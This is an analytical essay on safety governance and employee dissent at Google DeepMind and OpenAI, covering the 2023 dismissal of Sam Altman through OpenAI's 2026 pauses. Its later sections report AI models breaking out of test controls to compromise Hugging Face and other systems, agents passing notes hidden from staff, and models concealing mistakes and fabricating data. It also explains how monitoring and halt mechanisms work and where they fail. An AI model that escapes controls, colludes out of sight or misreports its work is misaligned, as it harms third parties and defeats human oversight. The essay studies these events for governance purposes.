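On paper, Google's reviewers now have more power than Gennai's reviewers had. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, while separate reviews cover the applications built on those models. The AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and Alphabet directors but only makes recommendations.

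Google DeepMind has also tightened its safety framework. Under the version in force when Brin wrote his memo, if available safeguards could not handle a model's risks, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a section on governance. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, Google DeepMind cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal body has approved a safety case for it. But the word "broadly" may leave room for internal deployment and small early releases. Outsiders would learn more from seeing the body refuse a release than from reading any description of its powers.

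Publishing safety reports has been a weak point for Google. In 2025 critics objected that it had released a Gemini model before publishing the model's safety report. Google released Gemini 3's safety evaluation alongside the model and gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access.

Google's next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, is some evidence that competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns. It arrived in September 2026, after a gap at the top of Google's range that *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) called long. Google had strong commercial reasons to release it widely, but at first gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described it as Google's most powerful model. A restricted launch is easier for a company to accept than no launch, since the company can still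 announce the product and start learning from users, but Bard's reviewers did not get even a restricted launch.

Google employees who object to a customer rather than a model seem to have less influence than they had in 2018. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent several months in early 2026 trying to keep Google from giving the Pentagon its AI without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recounts that he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Google signed the contract, and Turner resigned. His account is one-sided, and he admits that readers cannot check what he says about private conversations.

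Turner had reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit but could not easily replace a few stars. So he went to Jeff Dean, who in 2018 had pledged never to support the development of killer robots. Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that he used his leverage to stop Google's own deal. Dean later left to launch a startup, though Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him. Turner knows of no public evidence that Dean left because of the Pentagon deal.

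## OpenAI from 2019 to 2024: the board, the safety teams and Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power than Google's reviewers, who could only advise against a launch. It could dismiss the company's chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

Reporters had uncovered much of the story by 2025. In the spring of 2026, several of the people involved gave sworn evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to make Altman look bad. But the witnesses risked prosecution if they lied, and some had worked closely with Altman for years.

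### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. Two years later, its software beat top players at the video game Dota 2. According to Piedmont Exedra, Altman testified that the win convinced the founders they needed far more money for computers. Musk was willing to add a for-profit arm but wanted to control it, and the others refused. He stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million and left the board in February 2018.

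Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, raised about $50 million from charitable donors but thought the work would cost hundreds of millions and eventually billions. The directors approved a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI set up in 2019, and Microsoft later invested $13 billion. Altman told the court that this was the only way to pay for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Microsoft also supplied computing power and became his most important sponsor.

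The charity still controlled the subsidiary. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* compares the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation's ownership of the company that handles the Firefox browser's revenue. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified that she had thought the organization was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But she said the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

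By the fall of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The outsiders were McCauley, Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi points out that three of Altman's allies had left the board and nobody had replaced them. The outsiders therefore needed only one insider's vote to dismiss him.

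A separate committee, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed individual products. OpenAI and Microsoft had created it to examine potentially risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that the committee's procedures became "less slapdash" over time.

### Disputed approvals

"I was used to the board not being informed about things," Toner said in her deposition. She had given an example in 2024, saying that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, according to Silicon UK. Two of the directors who joined after the crisis, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had started as a research project, using a model that had already been available for months. This is a fair explanation of why nobody expected much of the launch, but directors responsible for a safety mission might still have wanted to know about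 it.

The other disputes concerned the safety board. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

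Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India, in an early version of its Bing chatbot, without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first told The New York Times that the tests had not used OpenAI's models. It later acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards. The breach was Microsoft's, and OpenAI had warned it against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The directors faulted Altman for not telling them about the breach.

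The most serious dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model could skip the safety board. Murati confirmed the substance of this under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

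It is unclear whether the model was reviewed before its release. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. But according to an unsigned Tokenfeed summary of Murati's deposition, she sent the model to the safety board anyway. Zvi, who is very critical of Altman, thinks the decision to skip the review was "not crazy" in itself, presumably because the model was so similar to one already in use.

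Altman denied misleading anyone on purpose. He blamed misunderstandings and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco reported in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*. He could easily have misremembered which of three features a committee had approved. The claim about the lawyers is harder to explain as a memory error, because Murati checked it with Kwon.

Nobody has shown that any of these releases caused serious harm. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that the directors could not accept an unreviewed release of GPT-4 Turbo even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but his point is sound. If the chief executive can decide which models need a review, the safety board can restrain him only with his consent.

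### Early release as a safety method

OpenAI had a safety argument for releasing products early. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay, Altman argued that gradual releases would give people and governments time to adapt and let OpenAI learn from its mistakes while the stakes were still low. The critic Sam Kriss has mocked this idea in a passage that appears in The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, describing it as getting lots of people to look for problems in today's chatbots so that a future AI won't kill everyone.

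Kriss underrates the argument. No group of testers can anticipate everything that millions of users will try, and a flaw does less damage in a weak system than in a powerful one.

But the method works only if somebody reads what the users report. Willison noted that evidence of the Bing chatbot's misbehavior appeared in a public support thread on November 23, 2022, during Microsoft's quiet trials. Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely the following February without an adequate fix. It soon told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft limited conversations to five messages only after that.

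The case for gradual release is also not a reason for a company to skip its own review. The safety board could have approved a trial in India as easily as a worldwide launch, and decided in advance which results would end the trial.

### Five days in November

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the request of other directors, he gathered evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" in a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Many of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Both also had broader doubts. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reported that Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and that Sutskever did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button".

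Two of the complaints in Hagey's account concern how Altman treated people who disagreed with him. Murati told directors that Altman had a toxic management style. He responded by bringing the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board because of it, though McCauley had said no such thing.

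Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman on November 16 and told him by video call the next day. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave the public no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive. Altman testified that the decision blindsided him and that he received little justification for it, according to Quartz (2026).

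The directors stayed vague largely to protect Murati, in Zvi's reading of Hagey's account, but they did not explain their reasons even to her. At one meeting, she and other executives told them that the whole executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

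Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI. More than 750 employees, nearly the entire staff, signed a letter threatening to accept unless Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever signed it. According to Particle's *OpenAI Trial*, Murati later testified that employees, not Microsoft, had organized the letter.

The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about a merger. He came to regret his part in Altman's dismissal and voted to reinstate him.

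Altman said he was willing to "run back into the burning building" only if OpenAI appointed a stable new board that "would work with me". By the following Tuesday he had won, with Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leaving the board and D'Angelo staying.

### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could legally remove Altman, but they could not make OpenAI's employees work under someone else, and the company's value lay mostly in those employees. OpenAI's structure was intended to resist investors, but it had made the company dependent on Microsoft, which already had the computers and rights to some of the technology and could rebuild much of OpenAI by hiring its staff. Once Microsoft offered everybody a job, directors who held out risked controlling a company with almost no employees.

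Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion and let them sell some of their stock. The crisis put the sale in doubt, so many had a financial reason to want Altman back, besides any loyalty to him. Others may have feared that OpenAI would collapse. Despite her complaints, Murati testified that she backed his return because the company was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. More than 750 people signed the letter, and it's impossible to separate these motives among them.

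The directors also could not use their best evidence openly. Murati had raised her concerns in private, and citing them would have exposed her to Altman, who might soon be her boss again. Employees therefore had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, engineers signed their dissents, and the director had to answer them.

Zvi blames the failure mostly on the directors' mistakes and thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else. Publishing two or three documented examples on the first day would probably have won over some staff, and telling Murati the reasons might have kept her on the directors' side. But Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have existed, so even a well-run dismissal could have failed.

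The directors had milder options, such as hiring outside investigators in October or suspending Altman while someone examined the 52 pages. Instead, they went from asking questions to the most drastic step available, and risked the board's authority by doing so. They may have feared that Altman would use a delay to push Toner out.

The new directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The day before the summary was published, The New York Times reported that Murati had taken her concerns to the board (Isaac, 2024). Murati told colleagues that she had only answered directors' questions.

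Zvi agrees with the lawyers on this point and calls the story of a coup by "the safety people" false. But the distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it sounds, because the directors had no inspectors of their own. If they could not trust what Altman told them about a review, they had no good way to judge whether the product was safe.

OpenAI also published a new safety plan in December 2023. Executives would decide whether a model was safe to release, but the board could reverse their decisions, Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. Blocking a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so directors might find it easier. They would still have to learn of the problem before the launch and be willing to oppose Altman, whose return had led to three of their predecessors losing their seats.

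### Superalignment and the testing of GPT-4o

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Several people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it the promised share. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had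 much more to do.

The promise set no deadline for delivering any part of the 20 percent, so the team had nothing to enforce, and OpenAI could say after ten months that a four-year promise was not yet due. But a team that cannot get computers in its first year is unlikely to receive the full amount after both its leaders have left.

On May 13, the day before it announced Sutskever's departure, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations in real time. The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. Employees also said OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

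OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A representative said the preparedness team, which ran the tests, had the full support of top executives. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes giving more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. About 50 experts had tested GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Most of the outside testers who spoke to Sherwood News thought OpenAI had a robust process and took safety seriously.

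Both accounts can be true. Outsiders may have spent months with unfinished versions while employees had only days to measure the dangerous abilities of the nearly finished model. A week may have been enough for a model that was not much more capable than GPT-4. The launch party is more worrying than the length of the tests, because a fixed launch date leaves people little room to act on a bad result.

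Later in 2024, OpenAI dissolved another group, the AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on it, left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her continue the work she cared about. She testified that it would be difficult for the company to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done". OpenAI's lawyers asked whether AI development required enormous computing power, and she answered that commercial products did but the mission did not necessarily. Under their questioning, she also said that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

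### The price of speaking after leaving

Leike criticized OpenAI publicly as he left, but few others did. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that this was because OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity had made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

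Hirschman thought that people's complaints carry more weight when they can leave. OpenAI's agreements had the opposite effect. The people who knew most about its safety work risked their savings if they left and then spoke out. Employees who wondered why former colleagues had gone might hear nothing from them, and could assume they had no complaints.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but a threat can work without being carried out. He wrote that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign many papers, but other executives had signed the exit letters, so senior people knew about the threat.

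For years, only insiders knew about OpenAI's practice of tying former employees' equity to non-disparagement terms. Within a week of the first public report, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not enforce the terms or cancel their equity. In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

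### What the trial settled

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

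The jurors therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether its products were safe. The judge had kept safety mostly out of the courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she told the lawyers, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*.

The testimony still turned several anonymous claims into sworn ones. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all said under oath that Altman had been dishonest or had misled people. Sutskever and Murati, both executives, had supplied the directors' evidence and then signed the letter calling for his return. Altman disagreed with all four and insisted that the crisis came from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

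Murati's conduct looks less consistent. According to a summary of The Verge's article *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, she discussed Altman's possible return with him during the crisis while privately supporting his removal. This does not disprove her account of GPT-4 Turbo, but it shows how hard it was for even a very senior critic to oppose Altman openly while he might come back.

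It is also uncertain whether the current directors could dismiss Altman. According to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court texts that Altman, Microsoft's Nadella and Bret Taylor had exchanged during the crisis. Taylor now chairs OpenAI's board. Altman runs both the for-profit company and the foundation that is supposed to oversee its chief executive. Molo asked him whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said he had "no present intent of doing so".

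## OpenAI in 2025 and 2026: warnings, security incidents and two pauses

Months before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that its newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. They worried that OpenAI could not judge how advanced the models were or keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no protections afterwards. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story on September 29, and Business Standard also ran it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

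The reported answer was about the schedule, not whether the monitoring was good enough. Even Robbie Miller's superior at Uber had promised to look into his complaint. By 2026 OpenAI had a written safety framework, an advisory group and a board committee for such concerns, but none of them seems to have helped the two employees.

### Who made the decisions

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained mostly about him. In 2026, however, staff told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

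Brockman also had power over the commercial side. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that in August he phoned the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and told her that her time at OpenAI was ending. An executive with responsibilities on both sides has to weigh the safety benefit of every delay against its cost to the business. This might explain why the reply to a warning about monitoring was about dates, though other executives may have written it.

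Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that employees had been taking security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Like the two employees who wrote the emails, they were asking for work that would not improve any product in the short run, but they mainly feared intruders, while the email writers feared what OpenAI might miss about its own models.

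OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has dedicated channels for raising concerns and acts immediately when outside researchers report a flaw. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged the company needed to improve its safety work faster. Independent researchers disputed that OpenAI acts immediately. They had found flaws that exposed employees' messages and users' ChatGPT conversations, and said the company disregarded them at first.

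### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

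Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had been cooperating for months beforehand. The agents had left each other notes that employees knew nothing about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

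OpenAI confirmed much of the two employees' complaint in August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

On the available evidence, the employees' warning about poor monitoring was sound, and OpenAI had time to act on it. The agents had cooperated for months, and closer monitoring would have given staff a good chance of noticing. The emails don't seem to have predicted this particular intrusion, though, and almost any serious incident would have seemed to prove such a general warning right.

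Other incidents followed or came to light, and 杨 reported that the total had reached a dozen or more by late September. OpenAI's models had tried, without instructions, to break into the systems of various organizations, including US government websites. They had also concealed mistakes, made up data and put files on the public internet without permission. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed incidents too, but OpenAI had the most. Part of the difference may come from how hard each company looks and how much it publishes, so the totals are a poor way to rank the companies' safety.

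Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, blamed both weak security and careless training that left the models inclined to behave this way. He did not think other AI companies were much better.

### The Preparedness team

OpenAI had set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to anticipate dangers of this kind. In a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, the company said the team would lead work to measure what frontier models could do and protect against catastrophic outcomes.

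The team's assessments fed into OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with a "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

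The Preparedness team had lost two leaders by mid-2025. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work at OpenAI in 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to recruiting by mid-2025. That December, OpenAI advertised for a new head, who would set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The post was in a larger group called Safety Systems, whose head, Johannes Heidecke, had also left by August 2026. So had the head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or mission work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

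OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that same month, as it had the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024. Directors can ask the head of a separate safety team why it skipped a test, but when several departments share the work, each can assume that another did it. There is still a reasonable case for sharing the work, because a small team of specialists cannot watch every training run, and the people who build a system may know best how it fails.

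### The first pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had separately suspended employees' access to a model trained for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that existing tests had not caught.

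On August 7, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit severe flaws in real software by itself, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and error. The pause covered models OpenAI intended to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused development because of safety concerns.

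The company used the time to separate its research systems more strictly and to extend its monitoring. It estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. If executives had acted on the two emails, they would have had to approve a considerable amount of computing power, perhaps on this scale.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The claim is partly believable, because the framework required action on Astra regardless of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI could not show that Astra was below the threshold, and it treated this uncertainty as a reason to slow down. NASA's managers had done the opposite with *Columbia* when they left it to engineers to prove the danger. But executives considered Astra a month after an embarrassing break-in, so nobody can say whether the rule alone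 would have made them slow down.

OpenAI had commercial reasons both to pause and to keep going. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a pause could put it behind its competitors. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the risk that they would quit gave safety staff some influence. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, welcomed the pause. She argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, however long that takes.

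OpenAI also said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Most of it dated from 2023, when a "Critical" model was only theoretical. Rules often need revising once people apply them, but the executives this rule had just slowed down would have to approve its replacement.

### The second pause and the withheld model

On September 20, a model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after the check began, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

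Monitoring had clearly improved. In the months before July, agents had cooperated without anyone noticing. Now staff learned of a problem within minutes, but they were slower to act on it. In August, OpenAI had announced that its safety, security and research teams would receive an urgent alert whenever a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, they took about five times as long.

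The August rule still gave employees below the top executives unusual authority to call a stop. They did not need Altman's or Brockman's consent, and the rule favored stopping when there was doubt. But only an alert could start the 30-minute clock, and unmonitored tests produce no alerts. The two employees had complained that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly.

During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. 凤凰网 reported that the company would not release it at all, while Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* attributed a halted launch to safety concerns. OpenAI gave up a product launch, at least temporarily, whereas it had put the launch date first with GPT-4o in 2024.

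### What people can stop under the November rules

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release.

The review before employees start using a model may be the most important change. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, applied the company's risk assessments to internally deployed models only "in some cases". In July, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies,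 urged OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use, which the November rules roughly require.

The same index recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The November rules let the group check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Unless OpenAI has also changed the 2025 provision, executives can still reject the group's advice. In that case, an employee who objects to a release has to persuade the group, which has to persuade the people who set the release date. The directors could intervene, but only if they heard about the dispute in time.

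*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described OpenAI's plans for safety cases on September 28. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but the company called that an "aspirational north star" because models develop unexpected behavior as they become more capable, and nobody can yet argue for their safety as rigorously as for the safety of aircraft.

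Even an imperfect safety case would have helped the two employees. Someone would have had to write down how OpenAI was monitoring the tests, and the two could then have pointed to what was missing. This works only if employees can read the document and attach their objections before anyone approves it. Engineers at Naval Reactors could do both, which mattered at least as much as the quality of the engineering argument.

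OpenAI also built a central system, called the Control Room, that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. The company is trying to remove the remaining delay. A reliable halt is especially important in research, which can involve more agents than any customer would use. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

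The Control Room only speeds up the last step, stopping a job once staff have decided to. It cannot make them decide sooner, and in September they took two and a half hours from starting to check the alert to stopping the job. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by having the monitoring system stop a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody needs the courage to order a halt in that case. 日本時事新聞 reports how quickly a halt order works but does not say who may give one, and it mentions no similar power for an employee who is worried about a job that has set off no alarm.

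The rules give every employee one definite right, which is to propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Executives may be more careful if they expect employees to push for publication. But the right applies only once something has gone wrong, so an employee who merely expects a failure cannot use it.

### Three dismissals

Shortly before OpenAI published the November rules, it fired three employees who had worked on the ideas behind them. Tomek Korbak had helped write the company's safety strategy and was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety cases program. Mikita Balesni had worked on testing whether models behave as intended. In October, the three addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the board's safety committee,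 the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had talked with people at other companies about how to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through her access to an executive's inbox. She said she had already asked the company to remove that access and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

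Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to be strict about confidential information, and working on safety does not excuse someone from the rules. But the three said that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the METR investigation and that they had followed the norms of the time. If so, their former colleagues could not easily tell which conversations might now get them fired.

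According to Korbak and colleagues, people who remained at OpenAI had become afraid to speak. The group had an obvious interest in making this claim, but also knew those people well. Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell in 2021 had likewise left staff to work out for themselves whether she had really been fired for dissent. An innocent explanation does little to reassure staff if the company will not give the details.

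The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organizations. It also asked the company to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Outside evaluators could report a problem without risking a career at OpenAI, though they would depend on the company for access.

### Did the warnings or the incidents change OpenAI?

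The order of events suggests that the incidents led OpenAI to tighten security after dissent had failed to. Employees had complained about security for years, and two of them warned about monitoring and saw no result. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion and cut its training systems off from the internet. In its August statement, OpenAI said the intrusion and Astra's abilities had added urgency, and did not mention the employees' warnings.

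But the company could adopt so many measures in four months only because people inside it had already been working on them. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped run its safety cases program. She also coined "pacing", the word that organizers used for a July open letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and that OpenAI put in the title of its August announcement. Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work before joining the company, and OpenAI now relies partly on such monitoring. The "Critical" threshold that slowed Astra came from a framework that safety staff began in 2023.

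Much of this was assigned work, so it is hard to call it dissent. If OpenAI was paying Wang to develop safety cases, she did not have to defy anyone to do it. There is also no public evidence that the two employees' emails influenced the August monitoring rules, even though the rules addressed their complaint. Executives may have reached the same conclusion from the intrusion alone.

Most likely, safety staff prepared much of what OpenAI later did, and the incidents determined the timing. Rosen's account of military innovation partly fits, since respected insiders had been developing a new way of working before the crisis. But they lacked the protection and promotion path that he thought such people need. Many of OpenAI's safety leaders had left by August, and three of the people behind the new measures lost their jobs in the fall.

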